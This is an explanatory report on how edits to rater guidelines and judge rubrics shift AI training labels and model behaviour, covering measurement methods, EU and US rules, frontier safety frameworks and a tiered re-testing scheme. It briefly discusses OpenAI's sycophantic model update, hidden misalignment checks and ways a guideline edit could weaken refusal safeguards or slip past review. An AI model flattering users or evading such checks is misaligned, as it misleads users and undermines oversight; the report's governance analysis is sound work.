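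Using two sets is good design, because a rubric that passes everything would look excellent on the first set alone. But the company often changed the rubric, the judge model and the number of repeated runs together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the wording. The severe cases were also deliberately unambiguous, so an edit that made a judge overlook borderline faults would have passed.

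The rerun should also include recent items from real use, because Ding and colleagues found that a judge's benchmark score can stay the same while its preferences shift elsewhere.

### Training on each set of labels

A 6% flip rate in the labels doesn't show how much a model trained on them will change. To find out, a team can train the same small model twice, once on the old labels and once on the new ones, using the same saved starting copy, prompts and settings. Both models then answer a new set of prompts, including plenty from any topic where labels flipped.

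Training also adds noise, because the order of the data and other random choices affect the result. Training several models on the old labels with different random seeds gives a measure of this noise. If those models refuse between 18% and 22% of medical questions, and models trained on the new labels refuse between 19% and 23%, the edit has had no clear effect, whereas a range of 35% to 40% for the new labels would show a clear effect.

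This method takes far more labels than a flip-rate test. Human annotators would need 667 hours to relabel 20,000 comparisons at two minutes each, so the method suits LLM judges better. A small model may also fail to learn a behavior that a larger one would. Testing one change in isolation would not have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update, where several changes seem to have combined.

Behavior tests on the full model include those combinations, but their coverage is limited. The Model Spec Evals, which Guo and Wolfe built to test how well OpenAI's models follow its published specification, contain 596 prompts for 225 clauses, or between two and three prompts per clause. If an edit made a model break one clause every time, its overall score would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. The sampling error on a score of 89% is about 2.5 points either way, so the fall could not be distinguished from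 sampling error. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view" and say that OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular issues.

A team can still learn more from such a suite by comparing the two models' results on each prompt. Since both models answer the same prompts, the flip rate and McNemar's test apply to their results as they do to labels.

### Deaths coded under two classifications

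Government statisticians have long labeled the same items under old and new rules. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) determines how countries record causes of death. When the United States moved from the ninth revision (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) in 1999, many causes suddenly seemed to become more or less common.

To measure the break, the National Center for Health Statistics took deaths from 1996, which it had already coded under ICD-9, and coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, published the first results, from 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

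$$C_i = \frac{\text{deaths from cause } i \text{ under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths from cause } i \text{ under ICD-9}}$$

*Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives final ratios of 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia. The count of Alzheimer's deaths rose because coders had previously put terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under a different heading. The count for pneumonia fell because the new rules more often treat it as a consequence of another illness, such as heart disease, which is then recorded as the cause of death.

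Without the ratios, the fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have looked much larger than it was. Recorded deaths fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, so the real drop was only 0.7%.

A comparability ratio measures only net change, so it can hide flips that offset each other. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, close to no change, although a substantial number of deaths moved into the category, mostly from pneumonia, and others moved out. In the example of risky requests, refusals won 200 times under the old text and 230 times under the new one. The ratio of 1.15 reflects the net gain of 30, not the 60 labels that changed.

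Anderson and colleagues also found that a ratio can go out of date. They estimated that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69, because doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more and more death certificates. CDC adds that one ratio may not suit every age group, race or sex. Similarly, a correction measured on last year's mix of user requests could be wrong once the mix changes, or when a developer applies it to a single language.

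Some of the differences came from the recoding process rather than the new rules. Software did most of the recoding, and its errors accounted for part of the fall in deaths attributed to tuberculosis and viral hepatitis. It also rejected about 20% of the records. Many of these were unusual deaths that needed a human coder, and most were missing from the first results. A guideline team that drops the items its raters find hardest would introduce a similar bias.

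The statisticians later released the double-coded records themselves. Miniño and Anderson report in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that the file has 2,318,212 records and that only 0.9% lack an ICD-10 code. They kept those records so that users could check whether leaving them out biased the results. With the file, anyone can calculate a ratio for a group the agency didn't report on. A developer that kept both labels for every item could let an auditor do the same.

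### Better models or different rules?

The pneumonia figures changed because the rules for measuring changed. AI developers run into the same problem when they compare models from different years.

Guo and Wolfe report that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of their prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. They expected some increase simply because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI calls this a "small effect" and considers most of the improvement genuine. It said much the same in February 2025 about earlier results. None of these accounts gives a figure for the effect.

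Scoring both models under both editions would supply one. With invented figures:

| | Old edition of the rules | New edition of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 80% | 76% |
| **New model** | 86% | 88% |

Reading down a column compares the models under the same rules. The new model leads by 6 points under the old edition and by 12 under the new one. Reading across a row shows how the rule change affected each model. The old model lost 4 points and the new one gained 2, which together account for the 6-point increase in the new model's lead.

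If a developer published only the right-hand column, readers would see a gain of 12 points, half of which depends on the choice of rules. If it scored each model under the edition in force at the time, they would see an 8-point gain, from 80% to 88%, that mixes the effects of the new model and the new rules. The full table supports the firmer conclusion that the new model is better under either edition. If the new model had scored 80% under the old edition, the gain would have depended entirely on the new rules.

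A developer can compare the old and new models without running the old one if it has stored the old model's answers. The comparison needs prompts that suit both editions of the guidelines, and the grader must stay the same. The prompts in Model Spec Evals test clauses of a recent Spec, so a rule that OpenAI has since dropped may have no prompt. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median score is at least 6. Replacing that model or moving the threshold would also change how compliance is measured.

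Sometimes an evaluation method changes without the developer knowing. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind one of the judges, and the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues write that confirming the product hadn't become worse took real investigation.

As a safeguard, Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore items from a fixed "anchor" set that people have already labeled. Since the anchors never change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. With 200 anchors and one check for every five new items, the method detected a real switch of judge model in all 60 simulated runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of text.

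Anchors are a valid check on a judge only while their human labels are still right. When a developer changes the guidelines, a judge that correctly follows the new text will appear wrong on every anchor the edit affects. The team then has to relabel the anchors under the new text and keep both sets of labels.

### Criteria that change during grading

People's standards can also shift before anyone edits the guidelines. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners grading a language model's outputs and calls this shift *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are.

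The participants were checking names and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets. Some wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which *most* of the entities were proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades. One instead gave a bad grade twice just to be consistent with previous ones.

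Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw. The study had only nine participants and one task, which is weak evidence for such a general claim, but later work has found something similar. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and ordinary users also refined and added criteria after reviewing outputs. The researchers ask whether this is real drift or whether people were overfitting by tailoring their criteria to the particular outputs they had seen. The 2024 finding is still influential. *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper on rubrics for LLM judges, names the tool from that study as its closest precedent.

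Criteria drift is another reason to have a control group in parallel labeling. Raters may change their standards while labeling 1,000 items, whatever the guidelines say, and the group working from the old text will show roughly how much. The control doesn't protect against drift in the person who writes the guidelines. If the owner reads the 60 flips, rewrites the rule until they come out right and then tests it on the same 1,000 items, the new edition will look better than it is. Testing the rewritten rule on new items would show whether it works more widely.

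## Does any law or standard require a record of guideline changes?

As of early December 2026, none of the rules in the table below expressly requires a developer to keep every edition of its rater guidelines. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice come closest, because they require records of how developers label data. California's SB 53 is stricter about recording changes, but it applies to a different kind of document.

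| Text | Does it cover rater guidelines? | Must old wording survive? | Which outsiders can see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, as labeling procedures | Not expressly | Authorities and certifiers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | By implication | Not expressly | Authorities, on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Partly, as methods of annotating data | Old model documentation, for 10 years | Authorities, on request |
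| California's SB 53 | No, it covers safety frameworks | No, but the developer must justify material changes | The public can see the framework |
| US rules on buying "unbiased AI" | Possibly | No | The agency buying the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | If the company includes them | For as long as the company decides | The company's certifier |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Not specified | An auditor the company hires |

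### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or law enforcement. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and trains it on people's ratings of old applications. Under edition 3 of the company's rating guidelines, raters mark down unexplained gaps in employment. Under edition 4, they ignore gaps, because many result from parents staying home with a child.

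The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the company's data practices to cover annotation and labeling. The company must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. *Annex IV* requires it to document its "labelling procedures" where relevant. *Article 17* requires a written quality management system with procedures for data labeling, record-keeping and modifications to the AI system. Together these duties cover the rule on employment gaps, although none mentions rater guidelines by name.

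It is less clear whether the company must keep edition 3. Article 11 requires current documentation, and a file that describes only edition 4 is current. Annex IV also requires a description of "relevant changes" to the system over its lifetime, but an entry such as "Retrained on revised ratings, June 2028" might be enough. The company must keep its documentation for 10 years, as Openlayer, a vendor of compliance software, points out, but this preserves the old rule only if the documentation included it.

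More detailed guidance could settle the matter. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor, has a separate section on tracking changes. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes a draft European standard, prEN 18286, that turns Article 17 into controls a company can implement and audit. Once the EU adopts and officially cites the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If it included a clause on keeping old labeling instructions, companies would have a strong reason to keep them.

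The documentation is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organizations that certify compliance. A rejected applicant can't demand it under these articles, but public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request it when their work requires it. An equality authority investigating the hiring tool could ask for the labeling procedures and, if the company had kept edition 3, compare the two rules.

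None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The rules for hiring tools and other systems in listed sensitive areas now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

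Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches its hiring tool in early 2027 might therefore go years without a duty to document its labeling. It could be unclear whether retraining under edition 4 ends the exemption. The Act has a related concept, "substantial modification", which can require a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) includes a system for evaluating job candidates among its cases.

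### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it for career advice. The model behind it falls under the lighter duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. Under *Article 53*, the developer must keep documentation of the model and its training up to date and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

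Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required documentation, which includes the training methods, the main design choices with their rationale, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". When a developer trains a model on human preferences, the rater guidelines largely determine what it optimizes for. Yet the developer could probably satisfy the requirement with a paragraph on helpfulness and safety that mentions no individual rules. The passage on data gives cleaning and filtering as examples of curation but, unlike Annex IV, doesn't list labeling.

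The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. The Transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, comes with a documentation form that covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. Signatories update the form when something relevant changes and keep the earlier versions until 10 years after the model's release.

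For general-purpose models, this is the closest thing to an audit trail in EU rules, but the Code requires developers to keep only the form, not the guidelines. If the form reads "Contractors compared pairs of answers under written instructions", a developer could issue 70 guideline updates in a year without changing the form.

Both sets of duties can also leave out some instructions. For example, the hiring tool's maker might build on another company's chatbot model. Annex IV requires the maker to explain how it used or modified that model, and to document its own labeling. The other company is responsible for the rules that the chatbot's raters followed, but it has only the lighter duties. If a rule had taught those raters to prefer confident self-description, the tool might favor boastful applicants, and neither company would have to include that rule in its documentation.

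Regulation 2026/1744 lets the AI Office demand access to the AI systems it supervises directly, require explanations, appoint outside auditors, and order a company to retain any documents needed to assess compliance. If a company refuses an inspection, the daily penalty can reach 5% of its average daily turnover. But a retention order can preserve only what still exists, so if a developer overwrites a rule in March and receives the order in June, the old wording is already lost.

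### Safety frameworks and training instructions

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a *safety framework*. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

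The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, similarly requires each framework update to include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Few companies appear to record changes to their rater guidelines this carefully.

Suppose a developer raises the capability level at which a model needs extra safeguards, so that they apply only once it can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. That changes the framework, so the developer has to explain the change under both sets of rules. Now suppose the developer tells raters to stop marking down answers that explain how a pathogen is grown. That edit doesn't change the framework, so it triggers neither duty on its own, though it might affect what the model will tell a novice. If the framework relies on refusal training as a safeguard, the developer may have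 to revisit the framework, but someone would first have to notice that the edit could affect that safeguard.

Under the Code, a signatory's report to the AI Office on a systemic-risk model also describes the principles the model should follow and how it should rank them. This is roughly what a behavior specification contains. As with the Model Spec, different sets of rater instructions could be consistent with that description.

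### US procurement and ISO/IEC 42001

The US government also has an interest in what developers tell their raters. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on how agencies should put these requirements into contracts.

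Rater guidelines would be good evidence of intent, because a rule that rewards one party's position shows a deliberate choice, while a biased answer might be an accident of training. But the order lets vendors disclose their judgments through a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or other documents, and directs agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. Under the memorandum, agencies collect basic documents such as a model card and can ask for more about training. A vendor could offer its rater guidelines, but neither the order nor the memorandum requires it to keep earlier versions.

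ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, is more useful for keeping records. It describes how an organization should manage its AI work and requires control over the documents the management system depends on, including their storage, retention and changes (e.g. version control). If a company counts its rater guidelines among those documents, it has to control changes to them, but it decides how long to keep old versions. Customers see the certificate but not the guidelines, so they can't tell whether the company kept last year's version.

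### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

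Each of the companies has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The list of commitments does not include the contents of the standards.

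The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. One company might treat rater guidelines as a safety control, while another might limit the term to access restrictions and monitoring software. The roadmaps may show which reading each company prefers. Even a very short standard for guidelines, requiring only an audit trail for the text and version tags on the labels, would improve on the laws above.

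### Why should an outsider see the guidelines?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to scrutinize frontier models before release. Testing a model shows what it does but often not why. If a model gives evasive answers about trade unions, the remedy depends on whether raters followed a rule on political topics, disliked the subject themselves, or had nothing to do with the evasiveness, but a tester can't tell which of these happened.

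Access also lets an outsider confirm or refute a company's account, such as Apple's denial that its policy had shifted. And a team that expects an inspection is more likely to keep its records in order. *TechOps* (2025) makes a similar general case for structured documentation and provides templates for the AI Act.

Developers have reasons not to publish the guidelines, and they differ in strength.

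**Trade secrets.** Good instructions take months of trial and error to write, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. But thousands of contractors at several vendors already read them, and some of these contractors work for competing developers, so the text is less secret than model weights. It also loses value with age, so a developer could publish replaced editions after a year or two and reveal little that competitors could use, unless most of the old rules were still in force.

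Users could exploit published rules. If raters reward full dosage information when a user appears to be a nurse, anyone who reads that rule will know to pretend to be a nurse. This is a good reason to withhold rules on dangerous subjects for as long as they apply, but not to withhold a chapter on tone.

A single sentence in a guideline can attract political pressure. One that lists Taiwan as a disputed territory could cause a diplomatic row, whatever the model tells users. Politico compared editions of Apple's guidelines and counted how often each mentioned Trump. Developers may respond to such attention by writing vaguer rules, which would leave raters to guess. However, keeping guidelines secret also protects developers that give in to pressure. If a government has a sentence changed, publication may be the only way the public finds out.

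### How confidential access could work

An auditor bound by a duty of confidentiality can check the guidelines without revealing them to competitors or users. EU law already takes a similar approach. Trade secrets that a regulator obtains under Article 53 of the AI Act stay confidential, and the AI Office may use what it collects under its new powers only to enforce the Act.

The auditor needs some assurance that the archive is genuine, which the developer can provide by publishing a *hash* of each edition on the day it takes effect. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different code, but nobody can recover the text from the code. Adding a long random string to the text first also stops outsiders from guessing a short rule and checking whether it matches. The developer later gives the auditor the texts and random strings, and the auditor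 recomputes the codes and compares them with the published ones. Everyone else learns only how many editions there were and when they appeared.

The auditor can then compare the archive with the copies that vendors received, and check each edit for a reason, an approver and matching tags on the labels. Checking a sample saves time but can miss a lot. Suppose a developer made 70 edits in a year and 7 of them skipped approval. An auditor who draws 20 at random will miss all 7 with probability

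$$\frac{\binom{63}{20}}{\binom{70}{20}} \approx 0.08$$

A sample of 20 will therefore usually expose a careless process. But if only one edit skipped approval, the auditor will miss it 71% of the time, and that edit could be an important one. Checking all 70 edits at half an hour each takes 35 hours, which is a small amount of work for a large developer.

The public report could then leave out the guidelines' wording and still give useful figures, such as 71 editions, 3 of them used before approval, and 4% of labels tagged with the wrong edition. It could also disclose that two edits followed requests from a government, without quoting either.

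Confidential access is weakest for that last item. It works well against competitors and tolerably well against users who would game the rules, but the regulator may be the source of the pressure. An agency that buys models under a neutrality rule could read a sentence on systemic racism and require its removal as a condition of the contract. An auditor independent of both the agency and the developer would reduce this risk, if the auditor's contract lets it report such a demand.

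Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business or keep out cheaper rivals. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor states the second interest openly, arguing that a credible market keeps careful auditors from being undercut. Their interest doesn't make the concern wrong. A developer choosing between an auditor who reads all 70 edits and one who asks only whether a change procedure exists has an obvious reason to prefer the second, unless the accord's standards rule that out.

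## Should a guideline change trigger re-evaluation?

Even with a complete record of a guideline edit, a developer still has to decide whether to re-evaluate the model, which means repeating safety or behavior tests after something that shapes the model has changed. The leading developers' safety policies call for new tests mainly when a model becomes more capable, when some months have passed, or when the model moves closer to release. An edit to rater instructions would seldom trigger new tests on its own.

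### What triggers new tests today?

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates such models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it explained that the new framework applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to new legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

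Two newer OpenAI texts focus on stages of a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, covers training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers the stages from research through staff use to public release.

| Document | Main triggers | Would a guideline edit set one off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability; release of a frontier model; a significant change in how people can use a model | Only if capability rose markedly |
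| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Materially changed capability or risk; a check every six months; optionally, an updated model | Possibly, once OpenAI releases a model trained under it |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Elapsed time (three to six months); a significantly more capable or riskier model | Not on its own |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Capability levels | Only if it moved a model toward one of those levels |
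| OpenAI, safety cases | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Not on its own, though the subject is close |
| OpenAI, Managing frontier AI risk | Moving to the next stage | Not on its own; the trained model meets the next stage's checks |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't treat added computing power as a reason to test again. OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds only to help decide which models its governance framework covers.

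Capability triggers can work well for capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company suspected that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, ran more evaluations, and concluded that it had. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

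Most guideline edits, however, change what a model tends to do more than what it can do. Suppose a developer tells raters to stop marking down answers that contain working attack code. The model will provide such code more readily, but capability tests may show no difference if they are run, as OpenAI's are, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The edit weakens a safeguard, because OpenAI's case for releasing a dangerous model can rest partly on the model's training to refuse. OpenAI promises a review if a safeguard isn't working as expected, but it must first find reasonable evidence of the problem.

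The Preparedness Framework also covers small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer would usually need to run some tests to detect such an increase.

Anthropic re-evaluates mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not it has released a model. If its guidelines changed as often as those for Apple's raters, they would be edited 17 to 35 times between reports. Anthropic has promised either to keep to the risk mitigations that a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes, so an edit to a rule described in one report might have to appear in a later one.

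Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives another reason to track guideline edits. It argues in part that the specific training processes behind the company's models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment, and those processes include rater guidelines and rubrics where Anthropic uses them. The company also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for training data or processes that conflict with its constitution. These searches could flag a conflicting guideline edit on the day someone makes it, but they would miss an edit that agrees with the constitution and has an unforeseen effect.

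According to *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind checks throughout a model's life whether it has reached one of the company's capability levels. In April the company added lower levels meant to reveal less extreme risks sooner. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports this change but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

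OpenAI's proposals for training runs come closest to addressing guidelines. Before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, OpenAI wants documentation that approaches the standard of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover how the team reviewed its datasets and tuned its graders, which score the model's answers. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

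An LLM judge's rubric is clearly relevant to a safety case. If someone edits the rubric during a run, the safety case's argument no longer describes that run. OpenAI could list such an edit among the events that reopen a safety case. In September, it still called safety cases an aspiration and was putting the proposals into practice.

### Test after every edit

The argument for testing every edit is that people are bad at predicting the effects of wording. Moving the exceptions to the front of a policy, without changing its meaning, altered about one in eleven of one judge's verdicts. A reward meant for one ChatGPT personality spread mentions of goblins to the others. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its sycophantic update: "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch." If nobody can tell a harmful edit from a harmless one by reading it, any rule that exempts some edits will let harmful ones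 through. Testing each edit separately also shows which one caused a change and gives authors no reason to understate their edits.

The cost of re-evaluating after every edit depends on the test. Rerunning an LLM judge on 1,000 items under both the old and new rubrics costs about $3, or $210 a year at 70 edits, the pace reported for Apple's raters. Training a small model on 20,000 new human-labeled comparisons after each edit would require nearly 47,000 hours of labeling a year, or about 25 people working full time. A large developer could afford even that. For comparison, Constantin reports that OpenAI accepts a computing overhead of about 20% for its new monitoring.

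Time is a tighter constraint than money. If retraining and fully testing a model takes two weeks, doing so for 70 edits one after another would take 140 weeks. The developer could run the tests in parallel, but then it would miss combined effects like those in OpenAI's sycophantic update. Seventy tests at the usual 5% threshold would also produce three or four false alarms a year even if no edit had any effect.

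Anthropic has found frequent testing hard to sustain. Under its first scaling policy, it ran capability tests every three months. One round finished three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Testing the full model after every guideline edit would require 70 rounds a year, compared with the four that Anthropic had found too many.

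### Test only the finished model

Guidelines affect users only through the model, which is also shaped by raters who follow the guidelines imperfectly, by other reward signals and by everything the model learned earlier. Testing the finished model measures the combined effect and can catch harm from any cause, including those missing from an edit log, such as raters pasting their tasks into a chatbot. It also avoids wasting effort on edits that someone reverses before training. Testers who don't know about the edits also won't limit their search to where the guideline writers expect problems.

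This is a strong argument, and most of the frameworks above follow it. Its weakness is that tests can catch only the problems they measure. Before the sycophantic update, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company's tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress, and no launch test covered sycophancy.

Final testing arguably partly worked, since expert testers had doubts and OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior or personality problems block a launch even when other results look good. Those changes close one gap, but the next edit may alter something else that nobody measures.

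Testers can use a record of guideline edits to decide what to add to an evaluation. If raters have a new rule about praise, for example, someone should count how often the model praises people. Without the record, testers have to guess which of the model's many properties might have changed.

Final testing also finds problems late. By then, months of training may have used the faulty labels, and a bad result doesn't show which guideline edit caused it.

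### Test according to importance

Clinical trials take a middle course, reserving formal amendments for significant changes. Annotation teams should do the same because testing capacity is limited, and a team that divides it equally between punctuation edits and changes to drug dosage rules will test the dosage rules badly. People may be poor at predicting how many labels an edit will change, but they can often judge what is at stake, such as when a rule covers overdoses rather than bullet points.

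Someone has to judge how important an edit is before measuring its effect, which is difficult. Nobody could have predicted from the wording alone which test score Chen and colleagues' seven-word edit would change. An exemption from further tests should therefore depend on a measurement as well as the editor's opinion.

The best policy combines parts of all these approaches. Every edit gets a test on labels, which takes little enough effort to run each time. Every finished model gets the full set of tests, because its behavior can change for reasons other than guideline edits. Between those two stages, more important edits get more testing.

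### A tiered rule, as an illustration

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that 4% of labels change when raters label the same items twice under the same guideline text.

| | Tier 1: correction of wording | Tier 2: clarification that moves some labels | Tier 3: change to what is permitted or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Prefer a answer" becomes "Prefer an answer" | "Serious symptom" gains a list that includes chest pain | Raters stop marking down diet plans of under 1,000 calories a day |
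| Evidence for the tier | A second reader sees no change in meaning, and fewer than 14 of 200 frozen items flip | The reader sees a change in meaning or at least 14 items flip, but the policy stays the same and the extra flips fall within the topic the author named | The edit changes which answers are acceptable or better, touches a rule that a safety report relies on, or clearly moves labels outside the named topic |
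| Tests | None beyond the 200 items | 300 items on the affected topic under the new text and 300 under the old | The Tier 2 tests; a small model trained on each set of labels; a new behavior test, run on the finished model with all the usual ones |
| Approver | Owner of the guidelines | Owner and a reviewer who knows the subject | Head of the policy area and head of safety testing, either of whom can refuse |
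| Time of testing | Before labeling | Before training; raters may start, but their labels stay out of the training data | Before labeling for the 200 items, before training for the small model, before release for the behavior test |

The threshold of 14 is based on the assumption that 4% of items flip without any edit. At that rate, about 8 of 200 items will flip on average, and 14 or more will flip about 3% of the time. Of 70 harmless edits a year, roughly two would therefore land in Tier 2 by mistake, and each would take 20 hours.

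Suppose 50 of the 70 edits fall in Tier 1, 16 in Tier 2 and 4 in Tier 3. Rating the frozen items, with three raters on each, takes 1,400 hours a year. The topic tests for Tiers 2 and 3 add 400 hours. The four Tier 3 edits need 20,000 new labels each, which adds about 2,670 hours in all. The total is close to 4,500 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to treat every edit as Tier 3. The developer must also pay for the training runs and wait, perhaps for several weeks, before a Tier 3 edit can affect a released model.

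To know whether an edit touches a rule behind a safety report, the team needs a list of those rules, which it may not have. OpenAI already requires its Safeguards Reports to match each way that severe harm could occur with the safeguards against it. One more column could list the guideline rules that teach the model to refuse. Someone would have to keep the column current, and if a rule were missing, the team could wrongly conclude that editing it didn't affect the report.

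Under the invented edit GC-118, raters stopped rewarding advice to see a doctor except for prescription drugs and serious symptoms. This changed which answers raters should prefer, so the edit belongs in Tier 3 even if few labels changed unexpectedly. Tier 3 would have required the team to write a test that counts how often the finished model recommends a doctor or pharmacist. A few hundred questions about medicines would probably include common painkillers, and the team would have seen the drop in recommendations before release. The testers might still not have thought to ask about someone who drinks heavily.

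### When authors classify their own edits

An author facing a product launch deadline has a reason to see a policy change as a correction. Honest authors also misjudge their own work. For example, OpenAI didn't announce its sycophantic update because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

Clarifications are especially hard to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic made two edits to its scaling policy and wrote that neither significantly changed the substance. One edit clarified that a threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic had always meant this, but the threshold changed for anyone who had read it the other way. A similar edit to an annotation guideline would change the labels of every rater who had understood the old text differently. Anthropic published a copy with the changes marked, so readers can judge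 for themselves whether the edits were significant.

One remedy is to give a reviewer the old and new texts without the author's reasons or proposed tier. The reviewer also chooses a tier, and the higher of the two applies. At half an hour each, reviewing 70 edits a year takes 35 hours, and each edit may wait a day for review. The reviewer shouldn't share the author's deadline, which could be hard to arrange in a small team.

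The developer can also pick ten Tier 1 edits a year at random and put them through the Tier 2 tests, which takes 200 hours. If 5 of the year's 50 Tier 1 edits belonged in a higher tier, the sample would have a 69% chance of including at least one of them. That is enough to discourage habitual misfiling but not to find every misfiled edit.

### When small edits add up

A test of single edits can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose each of 70 edits in a year changes the correct label for a random 0.5% of items, and no later edit changes any of them back. By the end of the year, the share of items with a different label is

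$$1 - 0.995^{70} \approx 0.30$$

Each edit would flip only about one of the 200 frozen items, too few to detect when eight flip anyway, so all 70 edits could pass as corrections. Real edits would probably add up to a smaller change, since many only fix typos and some reverse others. But an author could also split one big change into small ones to avoid Tier 3.

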